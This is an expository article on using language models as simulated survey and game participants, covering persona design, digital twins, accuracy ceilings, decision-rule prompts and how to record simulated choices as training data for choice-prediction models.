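# Language Models as Simulated Participants: Generating Training Data for Models That Predict Human Choices

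## Simulated participants and models that predict choices

Behavioural scientists study decisions by putting people in a situation, such as a bargaining game or a survey, and recording what they do. A simulated participant is a language model that takes the place of one of these people. The researcher gives the model a description of a person and the instructions of the game, and the model produces a choice. Since 2022, researchers in economics, psychology and political science have run thousands of experiments this way. Some researchers want to learn what a population thinks or how it behaves. Others want to predict what a given customer or player will do next, and they train a second model on the simulated choices to make that prediction. These aims require very different things from the simulation, and much of the argument over whether simulation "works" comes from confusing them.

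### Language models, prompts and characters

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. In symbols, the model is a conditional distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. To write a longer text, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and repeats. The text a user supplies at the start is called the prompt. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs.

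A language model's output can resemble one kind of person rather than another because of how its training text was written. The many people who wrote it disagree with each other, but each document is mostly consistent, so good prediction depends on inferring from the opening lines what sort of author is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small example using an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers: some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 ten-proposition articles, each from a single author whose type was not labeled, and trained a small neural network to predict the next item. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only the author who believes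 everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

The network as a whole did not describe its toy world consistently, but Andreas could make it write like one kind of author. A persona prompt ("You are a libertarian") is an attempt to do the same thing with words. Andreas points out that real models are much messier than this toy example. They infer their authors less clearly and contradict themselves within a single document.

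Developers of the chat models that most people use first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then adjust it on dialogues so that it gives helpful answers (post-training). Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a persona prompt has to shift the output away from a default character that is unusually patient and well informed.

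### What a choice predictor does

A choice predictor takes a description of a situation, often with facts about the person and their earlier choices, and outputs the probability that the person will pick a given option. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) explain that the output is a probability because people differ from one another and the same person does not always choose the same way twice. The predictor can be much smaller than a language model. The best network that Bourgin and colleagues found for their largest dataset had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while GPT-3, the language model used in the early simulation studies, had 175 billion.

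Training data are past situations paired with the choices made in them, and training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit those choices. Test data are pairs not used in training. When the goal is to predict new people, all of a person's choices must go in the same set, because a predictor trained on half of someone's choices can more easily predict the other half. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) scored each predictor on 100 human players who had contributed nothing to its training. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of choices where the predictor gave the higher probability to the option the person took. Another is squared error, which is 0.1² = 0.01 if the predictor outputs 0.7 for an option that 60% of people choose.

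### Will this customer accept this offer?

Suppose a phone company plans to offer its customers a discounted renewal. The company doesn't know that 70% of them would accept at 20% off and 30% would accept at 5% off. It writes personas for its typical customers and has a language model respond to both offers as each persona. Of the simulated customers, 95% accept at 20% off and 10% accept at 5% off. The company could do three things next.

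The company could treat the simulated answers as findings about its customers. It would then report that the bigger discount raises acceptance by 85 percentage points, when the true figure is 40. Average acceptance across both offers is 52.5% in the simulation and 50% in reality, so the simulation is accurate on that measure even though it overstates the effect of the discount by a factor of about two. Simulating more customers would not correct this bias. It would only reduce random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of simulated customers.

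Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, treat this as an estimation problem and require researchers to collect a validation sample, a small set of real human answers, to measure and remove the model's error. Without one, changing the model or rewording the prompt was enough to change the size, statistical significance and even the sign of the estimates in their finance and politics applications. In their view, simulated people can amplify a human sample but cannot fully replace it. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, reach a similar view of research meant to confirm a hypothesis. They argue that a match between model and people in one study cannot guarantee that the next will be free of bias. They are less strict about exploratory work, where a simulated result only helps to decide which human study to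 run.

The company could instead give the language model one customer's contract and past renewals and ask how likely she is to accept. The model's forecasts then only have to be accurate for customers whose answers the company has held back, even if the model doesn't represent customers in general faithfully. Ludwig and colleagues require "no training leakage", meaning that the test cases must not appear in the text the model learned from. If the results of last year's campaign are online, a test on that campaign may measure the model's recall instead of its ability to predict.

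The wording of the prompt does not determine which of these uses applies, because a role-played answer can also be scored as a forecast. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports tests of a prompt that tells the model to "answer as a real person with these traits" and one that asks it to predict that individual's most likely response. Under both prompts, more detailed profiles improved accuracy, but with diminishing returns.

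How good are direct forecasts at present? Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical survey of the field, calls language models "excellent" at prediction and places the academic dispute in measurement and interpretation. The success Recht cites is at forecasting the outcomes of randomised trials, which are facts about groups. Single people are harder. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, tested prediction of individuals' answers and choices in 29 domains, and leading general-purpose models reached a mean accuracy between 0.393 and 0.418. Chiron, a language model that Ye and colleagues trained further on human records, reached 0.504. (Many of the questions offer more than two answers, so a half is better than coin-tossing.)

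The remaining option is to use the simulated choices as training data. The company simulates thousands of customers facing many different offers, trains a small predictor on their choices, and applies it to real customers. This use can tolerate some errors that would invalidate a published finding. With the figures above, the predictor would forecast "accept" at 20% off and "refuse" at 5% off, and each forecast would be correct for 70% of real customers, which is the highest accuracy possible from the discount alone. But its probabilities would still be wrong, so of 1,000 customers offered the larger discount, the company would expect 950 to accept when only 700 would.

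The relation between situation and choice must be the same for simulated and real people, at least as far as which option is more likely. Suppose real customers suspected a catch in any discount above 30%, and simulated ones did not. The predictor would learn the wrong rule for those discounts, and more simulated data would only reinforce it. In the hotel-booking game of Shapira and colleagues, predictors with enough simulated players in training were more accurate on human players than the same predictors trained on 110 people, but their probabilities were less reliable. Such a test requires human data, and all three uses need some to check whether they have worked, though a forecaster can often get it by waiting to see what customers do.

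### Why researchers want simulated data

The obvious advantage of simulated participants is their low cost. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on the simulated half of a study of how Americans describe the two main parties. The experiments in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) took minutes and cost very little.

To collect human data for the hotel game, researchers built a mobile app, put it in two app stores and recorded play from May to November 2022. In that time, 210 people finished all six stages. Shapira and colleagues later generated 4,177 players from a single language model. They mention further difficulties with human data, such as the legal work of storing people's choices and participants who stop paying attention. Privacy also restricts sharing. Ye and colleagues note that participant-level records from experiments are rarely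 public, which leaves modellers with published averages.

Even well-funded projects run short of participants. Two public competitions in predicting choices between gambles, held in 2015 and 2018, had only 90 and 210 problems respectively, because each problem needed many participants to produce a stable average.

Hullman and colleagues list more ambitious hopes, such as simulating elites, small minorities and people in the past, or fielding questionnaires too long for a human to finish. Simulation would add most in these cases, but they also have the fewest human answers to check it against, so they probably warrant the least enthusiasm.

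### From cognitive theories to language models

Researchers trained predictive models on artificial choices before today's chatbots existed. Bourgin and colleagues started from the poor performance of standard machine-learning methods on the 2015 gamble problems. Methods given only the payoffs and probabilities had squared errors of 0.055 to 0.074, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST, a psychological theory that combines an estimate of each gamble's expected value with several human tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome.

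Bourgin and colleagues used the theory, BEAST, to generate training data. They ran it on roughly 100,000 invented problems, trained a neural network to reproduce its predictions, and then continued training the network, in very small steps, on the few human choices available. The error fell to 0.0053, about 24% below the best earlier result.

For their next experiment, which matters more for later work, they collected 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 gamble problems and varied how many of these problems the network could learn from. When it learned from 1% of the training problems, about a hundred, training it first on artificial data from BEAST reduced its error from 0.039 to 0.016. When it learned from all of them, the artificial data made almost no difference: the error was 0.00947 without them and 0.00945 with them.

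Language models entered this field as substitutes for survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 first-person backstories taken from real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and had it complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for…" and its counterparts for 2012 and 2020. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 in 2012 (0.404 in the survey), 0.432 in 2016 (0.477) and 0.472 in 2020 (0.412). They coined "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model reproduces the patterns of attitudes within human groups. But the backstories included party and ideology, which already reveal much about how a person votes. GPT-3's predictions matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, but in 2020 they matched those of only 53% of pure independents.

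Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated behaviour rather than survey answers. One of their tests was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Across 10,000 pairs of names, the largest model they tried on the game almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or less, much as people do. Smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer. But more capable models were not always more humanlike. On general-knowledge questions, most participants simulated by newer models gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

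Horton and colleagues named the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after the perfectly rational *Homo economicus* of economic theory, and proposed using it as economists use a theory, to explore ideas cheaply before confirming them with people. In one experiment they repeated a 1986 survey in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. GPT-4 answered 100 times for each of 24 combinations of six political personas and four price rises. Its answers were harsher for larger rises and milder for right-leaning personas. In about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical, which would be very unlikely with 100 people. Horton and colleagues also warn that these models are trained partly on published social science, so they can reproduce a famous result from memory.

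In 2024, Shapira and colleagues combined the two lines of research by generating training data with a language model instead of BEAST, which Bourgin and colleagues had used. A language model can produce a choice in any situation that can be described in words, including ones no theory covers. But psychologists had built BEAST for gambles and tested it on them, while a language model has no such record in a new game.

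The work now follows a fairly settled series of steps. A researcher writes the personas, runs the game, and records each choice together with the situation that produced it. The researcher then compares the simulated choices with human ones, trains the predictor, and corrects it with whatever human data are available. Mistakes in early steps affect later ones. For example, if the personas all lead to the same choice, the predictor can't learn from them how people differ.

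## How a persona is written into the prompt

Persona prompts range from a few words to the transcript of a two-hour interview. Longer prompts cost more to collect and usually tie the simulated participant to a real individual. So far, the extra detail has improved predictions of people's opinions much more than predictions of their choices in games, which is a problem for anyone training a model to predict choices.

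### From a single trait to a life story

For the phone company, a one-line persona might read "You are careful with money." The researcher doesn't need to collect data to write this, only to pick a trait that theory or common sense connects with the choice. The model then fills in how a person with that trait would choose. Horton and colleagues used political personas of this kind for the snow-shovel question. Shapira and colleagues used eight personas in the hotel game. Traits are an easy way to make simulated choices vary, but they don't show how many real customers are careful with money or how much it affects what they accept.

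A demographic profile might read "You are a 46-year-old white woman, politically moderate, and a Democrat." The facts come from a census, a survey or the company that recruited the participants, so the researcher can at least match the make-up of the real group. The profile is supposed to move the model's answers towards those of similar people, but it helps little in predicting any one person's answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a language model five such facts about each of 1,052 American adults and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched people's real answers 60.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for giving everyone the sample's most common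 answer. Using a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better, at 59.7%.

A backstory is a first-person life story, such as "I grew up outside Toledo, the youngest of four, and kept the books for a dentist until my own kids came along." In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) has base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained, write these stories in reply to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself". The story then goes at the start of the prompt, and a base model answers the survey or plays the game as the narrator. The story gives facts such as age and hometown, and its tone and choice of subject hint at values it doesn't state.

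Kang avoids chat models, believing that post-training suppresses the ambiguity and variety of real people and that many of the reported failures of simulation come from telling an assistant to play a human.

The narrators of these stories don't exist, so Kang has to fit them to a real population. A demographic survey of each narrator yields probabilities for its age group, party and so on. The score for pairing real person *i* with story *j* is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of that person's traits:

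w(i, j) = P(trait 1 matches) × P(trait 2 matches) × … × P(trait k matches)

If a story's narrator is 90% likely to be in a given age group, 80% likely to be a woman and 50% likely to be a Democrat, the story's score for a Democratic woman in that age group is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. One procedure gives each person their highest-scoring story, even if two people share it. Another maximises the total score without using any story twice.

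Base models came closer to the spread of opinions in Pew Research Center surveys with matched backstories than with other kinds of persona. In games between supporters of rival parties, the simulated players also reproduced people's favouritism towards their own side. Both results are about populations; a matched backstory shares a real person's demographics but has no link to that person's own decisions.

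### Digital twins from surveys and interviews

A digital twin's persona prompt consists of one real person's own words or answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public collection of material for twins, gathered from 2,058 Americans. Each participant answered 500 questions over three sessions, about a week apart. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences such as risk aversion. They also included well-known experiments on biases in judgement and a pricing study, in which people decided whether to buy each of 40 products at random prices. A fourth session, at least two weeks after the third had opened, repeated the bias experiments and the pricing study. Participants spent an average of 2.4 hours on the four sessions and were paid $37 in total.

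To make a persona prompt from such data, researchers mostly paste it into the prompt. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which uses the same data, prints part of a full persona. The persona lists hundreds of questions, each with its type and numbered options, followed by a line such as "Answer: 2 - Midwest". Researchers hope that a model given someone's measured tendencies will apply them to new decisions, so that a simulated person who took few risks in one set of gambles will also take few in the next.

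Toubia and colleagues kept the bias experiments and the pricing study out of the persona as held-out human data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the digital twins built from these personas have an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 of what people achieve in matching their own earlier answers. It also calls every digital twin a "lossy representation" of the person, since no set of questions captures everything.

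Park and colleagues collected interviews as well as surveys. An AI voice system conducted the interviews, asking 99 scripted questions about people's lives and views and roughly 82 follow-ups per person. The script came from the existing American Voices Project, so the researchers could not tailor it to their own tests. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words. One described growing up in a rural town with "more cows than people", an untreated head injury, and years of depression in high school that a Pink Floyd album helped with.

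Each prompt contains the full transcript and up to four survey questions. It instructs the model both to answer "exactly as this person would" and to predict how the person answered, which mixes role-play with forecasting. For twins built on survey answers, Park and colleagues removed the question being tested from the persona. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script.

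Interviews help the model because they contain facts it can use to infer other answers. Park and colleagues count about one in ten survey questions as answered directly in the transcripts, and about four in ten more as answerable by inference. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The way people talk seems to matter much less. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, and when they deleted a random 80% of each interview, it was still 67.1%. These results conflict slightly with Kang's emphasis on the narrator's voice, although Kang works with base models and scores whole populations.

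### The test-retest ceiling

People don't give the same answers every time, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match all of them. In both projects, participants took the test again about two weeks later. In Park and colleagues' study, they repeated 79.5% of their own survey answers. This is the test-retest ceiling, and researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by it. For twins built from interviews, the division is

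69.4% ÷ 79.5% = 87%.

The original 2024 version of the study used the older model GPT-4o and reported 85%, the figure most later work quotes. For Twin-2K-500, the ceiling is 81.7%, and 72 ÷ 81.7 gives the 88% above.

These ratios are nearly nine-tenths, but they overstate how much of a person the twins capture, because a method that treats everybody as identical also gets a high ratio. Giving each participant the most common answer scores 59.3%, which is 75% of the ceiling. A more demanding measure is how much of the gap between that score and the ceiling a method closes. For interviews this is (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 50%.

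| What the model had about the person | Accuracy on the General Social Survey | Share of the ceiling | Share of the distance from most common answer to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
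| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The accuracies are from Park and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Demographic profiles reach 76% of the ceiling but provide only a twentieth of the possible improvement that depends on knowing the individual. Interviews and survey answers clearly help, and they work better together than alone.

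Toubia and colleagues score answers differently, so their 88% is not comparable with Park and colleagues' 87%. They score predictions on yes-or-no questions as right or wrong, but give partial credit on numerical questions, where the score is 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale. If someone answers 4 on a five-point scale and the twin answers 3, the twin scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A predictor that always answered 3 would average 0.70 even if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. Twin-2K-500 mixes many kinds of question, so 0.70 is not its baseline, but a score of 0.72 is hard to interpret without one.

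The rate at which a person's repeated answers agree is not a strict ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. Suppose a customer would accept the same offer 80% of the time, at random. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a predictor that always predicts "accept" is right 80% of the time. Part of a person's apparent unpredictability is noise in the single answer used as the standard.

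Park and colleagues' results are much worse for behaviour than for attitudes. Their participants played five economic games for real money, including the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Twins with only demographic facts had an error of 0.27, and twins with both interview and survey answers had an error of 0.29. The two-hour interview, which added nine points of accuracy on the survey, did not improve predictions of these choices. The choices of twins given more information also correlated less with those of the people they represented (0.45 to 0.50, against 0.56 for demographic twins).

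Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of what people have done. For the phone company, these would be a customer's past renewals, which it already has and which cost far less than an interview.

### Prompts that state a decision rule

A researcher can also leave out the identity and describe how the simulated participant should decide. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this with formulas from psychology and economics. The language model plays the court in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. It reads the evidence in three rounds, and after each round it gives a probability of guilt and chooses to convict or acquit.

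The most important formula is Grether's α-β model, which describes how people revise a belief. For two possibilities, guilty and innocent, it amounts to

new odds of guilt = (strength of evidence)^β × (earlier odds of guilt)^α,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty. Setting α and β to 1 gives Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine the two. With β below 1 a person underreacts to evidence, and with α below 1 they neglect what they knew before.

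Suppose the probability of guilt starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a witness's testimony is eight times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, the odds become 8 × ¼ = 2, a probability of 67%. With β = 0.5, the testimony counts for less and the odds become √8 × ¼ ≈ 0.71, or 41%, so a court that convicts above 50% would now acquit. With α = 0.5 instead, the starting odds count for less and the result is 8 × ½ = 4, or 80%. The prompt contains the formula and its parameter values, but the model has to judge how strong the testimony is.

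Bourgin and colleagues used a theory that required numerical payoffs and probabilities, but a language model can apply a formula to text such as a witness statement.

Cheng and colleagues then compared formulas with personas on real verdicts. They fitted α, β and a conviction threshold to each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and tested prompts on ten sessions chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2% of verdicts with the formula and 71.1% with a persona. GPT-5.4 matched 78.2% with the formula and 73.6% with a persona. The five stronger models gained between 4.7 and 9.1 percentage points with the formula, though the paper's main text writes these gains as plain percentages. Two Llama models each did about two points worse with the formula.

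The experiment compares exact numbers with a rough verbal description of the same tendencies, so it supports a narrower claim than "rules beat identities". The persona prompts contained no name, age or occupation. They described the tendencies in sentences such as "You are anchored to your starting position", in four versions that covered high and low α and β. The result is also not a forecast, because Cheng and colleagues fitted the numbers to the same verdicts they used for scoring, and a fitted threshold reflects how often that court convicted. Fitting three numbers to about 127 cases per session leaves limited room for overfitting, but a fair test would fit them on some cases and score the others.

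It is also hard to be sure that the formula changes the model's behaviour. One of Cheng and colleagues' rules moves the belief halfway back to its starting point, which the case descriptions set at 50%. A belief of 90% would become 70%, so a court that convicts above 50% would reach the same verdict. Yet after the first round, with the strongest evidence shown first, GPT-5 convicted in 26.1% of cases under this rule and 87.0% under Bayes' rule. Something besides the formula must be responsible. The prompt for the halfway rule also describes the court's prior as one that "leans towards non-guilty", and the model was free to use a conviction threshold above 50%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts mix formulas with description, and regard the two methods as complementary.

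Prompts based on level-k reasoning, a theory of how many steps ahead players think about each other, are of the same type. They matter most when a researcher applies a simulation to a new game.

### Do simulated participants act on their stated beliefs?

A researcher who writes "careful with money" into a prompt assumes that the model will apply the trait when it chooses. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, checked this kind of assumption by asking the model how a trait should affect play in the trust game and then watching the simulated participant play. In this game, the first player has $10 and sends any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return.

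The researchers first asked three language models how attributes such as age, education and openness to experience would affect the amount the first player sent. Each model then took the first player's role as 50 different personas. The researchers ranked the levels of each attribute by the predicted amount and again by the amount the personas sent. They computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

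When the question was about dollars sent, the median correlation across nine attributes was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. These numbers are rough because some attributes have only two levels, so their correlation can only be 1 or −1, and because with 50 personas, each level has few personas.

The models did much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Mannekote and colleagues measured the share of variation in transfers that an attribute accounted for. For openness, the share implied by the models' dollar predictions differed from the share in their play by 0.54 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dollar predictions generally overstated how much attributes would matter.

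Writing the expected pattern into the prompt does not reliably make a model follow it. When the researchers gave each model its own predictions before it played, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When they gave it a slightly altered pattern instead, all three models followed it poorly, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. This is a problem for a researcher who wants simulated participants to behave according to a particular theory.

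In another test, a model predicted its own transfers over six rounds to a partner who returned a fixed amount. Its errors were mostly larger for rounds further ahead.

All three models are small and old by now, and Mannekote and colleagues expect that models which reason before answering may be more consistent. No humans played in these experiments, so consistency means only that a model's play agrees with its own predictions. A model could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about people. But researchers can't reliably steer an inconsistent model by changing its persona, and they can check for consistency before paying for any human data.

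### Sampling a population of personas

Each persona produces one simulated participant, and training data require thousands. The safest way to choose personas is to copy real people one at a time, as Park and colleagues did, because each copy keeps a person's natural combination of traits. But the copies also reproduce the sample's imbalances unless the researcher weights the copies. In Park and colleagues' sample, only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and 35.3% were Democrats, against a target of 27.0%.

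When researchers have no real people to copy, they often draw each attribute separately. Mannekote and colleagues took demographic profiles from an existing bank of personas and added five personality scores at random, independently of everything else. Each attribute can then have the right overall distribution while the combinations are wrong. Toubia and colleagues tested 1,326 pairs of traits and demographic facts in their data and found significant correlations in 509, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Independent draws lose all of these correlations. For decision rules, the population consists of parameter values. In one test, Cheng and colleagues drew α and β from the pairs they had fitted to the 446 court sessions, which is better grounded than picking numbers from a range.

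Even a well-chosen population can produce monotonous choices. Suppose the phone company writes 1,000 personas who differ in age, income and thrift, and the model's probability of accepting a 20% discount ranges from 60% to 97% across them. The temperature setting controls how random the model's draws are. At a low temperature, the model returns its most likely answer nearly every time, so practically all 1,000 customers accept. (Mannekote and colleagues used a temperature of 0.05, close to the minimum of 0.) A higher temperature restores some refusals. But if thrift has little effect on the model's probabilities, thrifty and extravagant customers will refuse about equally often, and a predictor trained on their choices will give thrift little weight.

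Park and colleagues measured how much a persona changes the model's answers by also running the model with no information about the person. For 200 participants, twins with demographic profiles gave the same answer as this blank simulation 75% of the time and the same answer as the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, twins matched the blank simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The standard deviation of answers across the sample was 70% of the human value with demographic profiles and 87% with the richer prompts. Twins and simulated social groups differ from real people and groups in several ways, and uniformity is among the easiest to detect early. To check for it, a researcher can have the model play the game once without a persona, then with the personas, and count how many choices change.

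## How the game is run and the choices are recorded

### One session, step by step

Suppose the phone company wants to know how customers respond to three renewal offers, one a year. For each simulated customer, a short program writes a prompt that begins with the persona and the rules: the customer will see one offer a year and must answer "accept" or "refuse". The program adds what a real customer would know in the first year, such as the current bill, the discount and a rival's price. It then finds the choice in the model's reply, works out the consequences (a new monthly bill, say) and adds them to the prompt as feedback, followed by the second year's offer.

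The model retains nothing between rounds. To get the second choice, the program has to send the persona, the rules and the first offer again, along with the first reply and the feedback. A simulated participant's memory of the game is therefore whatever text the program includes. In repeated games, such as the hotel game, the researcher must decide whether to include every past round, the last few, or a summary. Some chat products, by contrast, carry information from one conversation to the next, so one simulated customer's answers can influence another's.

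The model doesn't have to play every round itself. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, simulated sessions that people had already completed. In the original sessions, a chatbot asked each participant a few questions, about music for example, and then posed a decision, such as which of two teaching jobs to take. Pilli and Nallur gave a language model the participant's demographic details, the study instructions and the transcript of the real conversation, with the person's replies entered as though the model had written them. The model supplied only the final choice, so each simulated participant reached the decision after the same conversation as the real one. When a model plays all the rounds, an odd choice in the first year changes everything it is shown afterwards.

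### What has to match the human study, and what can't

To compare simulated choices with human ones, researchers need to give both groups the same wording, payoffs, order of options, number of rounds and visible history, because small differences can change the answers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, gave ten models political survey questions in four versions, with the options in either order and with or without letter labels. When they restricted the models to the listed options, agreement among the four versions averaged 0.74 for the largest models and 0.18 for the smallest, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Models have also changed their play in the 11–20 game, a number-picking game that tests strategic reasoning, when researchers changed the language or the role.

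The simulation has to match the human study, including its flaws. In Pilli and Nallur's job problem, the participant's current job was always listed first, so a preference for the current job can't be distinguished from a preference for the first option. A simulation that corrected the order would no longer test the same thing.

Researchers can't pay a model the way they pay people. They can state in the prompt that a choice is worth $10, but the model doesn't receive the money. Pilli and Nallur paid people $8 an hour to take part, but the participants' decisions were hypothetical, so the difference in payment between people and models was smaller than in a game played for money.

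Simulated participants also can't match people's fatigue, because a model reads the same text without getting tired. Half of Pilli and Nallur's participants first had a demanding conversation, in which they compared artists' fees and had to remember one artist's details. They rated its mental demand at 3.28 on average, against 1.97 for an easy conversation, and took longer to answer. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a companion study of six decision problems with 1,648 people, found that the demanding conversation made people more susceptible to framing, where a change in presentation changes the choice. The study measured this with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions and runs from 0 (no difference) to about 3.14 (100% against 0%). For an environmental message about public transport, h rose from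 0.23 to 0.57 in people but fell slightly in GPT-4.1, from 2.22 to 1.98.

Human studies test for inattention. Pilli and Nallur told participants to type "I don't know" as the answer to one question, and their analysis covers 1,100 of the 1,256 people they recruited. Such checks make the human sample more like the simulated one, but they don't help the phone company, because some of its real customers never open the letter.

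### What to record

A simulated choice is only useful as training data if the record shows what produced it. For the phone company, one row might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | gpt-4o-2024-11-20, 3 March 2025 | One product name can cover several models |
| Full prompt | Rules, offer and system instructions, word for word | Small changes in wording can change choices |
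| Persona | Customer 412: aged 46, careful with money | Lets the researcher test whether personas affect choices |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, no fixed seed | Shows how much randomness to expect |
| Round and history shown | Year 3, with years 1 and 2 in full | Defines the situation the predictor will learn from |
| Raw output | "I'd take it, since switching is a hassle." | Allows the researcher to correct parsing mistakes |
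| Parsed choice | Accept | The outcome the predictor will learn |
| Probability of each option | Accept 0.7, refuse 0.3 | Shows how close the decision was |
| Failure to answer | None | Reveals missing data |

The last field is for cases where the model declines to answer or gives an unusable reply, not for customers who turn down the offer. These failures are a problem if they are more common for some personas or offers than others. If the model declines to play customers in debt, for example, deleting those rows removes the people most likely to refuse a renewal. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong in their test of individual predictions. In most of their other comparisons, they excluded any set-up in which more than 10% of answers were invalid.

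Most of these fields appear in GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) introduce in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. A panel of up to 80 experts voted on the items, and each item needed more than two-thirds support. GUIDE-LLM also covers whether the model kept a memory between sessions, how much reasoning it was set to do, and how the researchers handled malformed replies. Conversation transcripts did not get enough votes, so they are optional. When the model is the participant, the transcripts are the study's data, so making them optional may better suit studies that use a model for tasks such as tidying data.

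Even a complete record won't let someone reproduce every choice. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that hardware can make outputs vary even at a temperature of 0, and that some newer models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends archiving the raw outputs. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) sets a more realistic target for repeating a study, which is to get similar distributions over many runs, within a margin fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations.

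### A sampled choice or a probability

Researchers usually record the word the model outputs and discard the probabilities it was sampled from. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, propose keeping these probabilities, which they call "model belief".

They look for the first token that settles the choice. In "I would choose to accept", it is "accept". Sun and Zhang take the probabilities of the available options at that position and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

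b(j) = P(j) / (sum of P over all the options).

If "accept" has probability 0.63, "refuse" has 0.27 and other words share the remaining 0.10, the model belief for accepting is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.7.

A single sampled choice is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of N independent choices has variance 0.21/N. To estimate this probability to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the company would need about 2,000 runs. If the model answers with a single word, the company can read the probability of 0.7 directly from one run, with no sampling noise.

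Some noise remains when the model writes something before it chooses, because the probability then depends on what it wrote. Suppose half of the replies open with a remark about the generous discount, after which the model accepts with probability 0.9, and half open with a worry about the contract, after which it accepts with probability 0.5. The recorded probability still averages 0.7, and its variance is 0.04, about a fifth of the variance of a sampled choice. Sun and Zhang prove that, in general, recording the probability gives the same average as recording a sampled choice and never a larger variance. The proof requires the program to sample in proportion to the model's probabilities, which means a temperature of 1.

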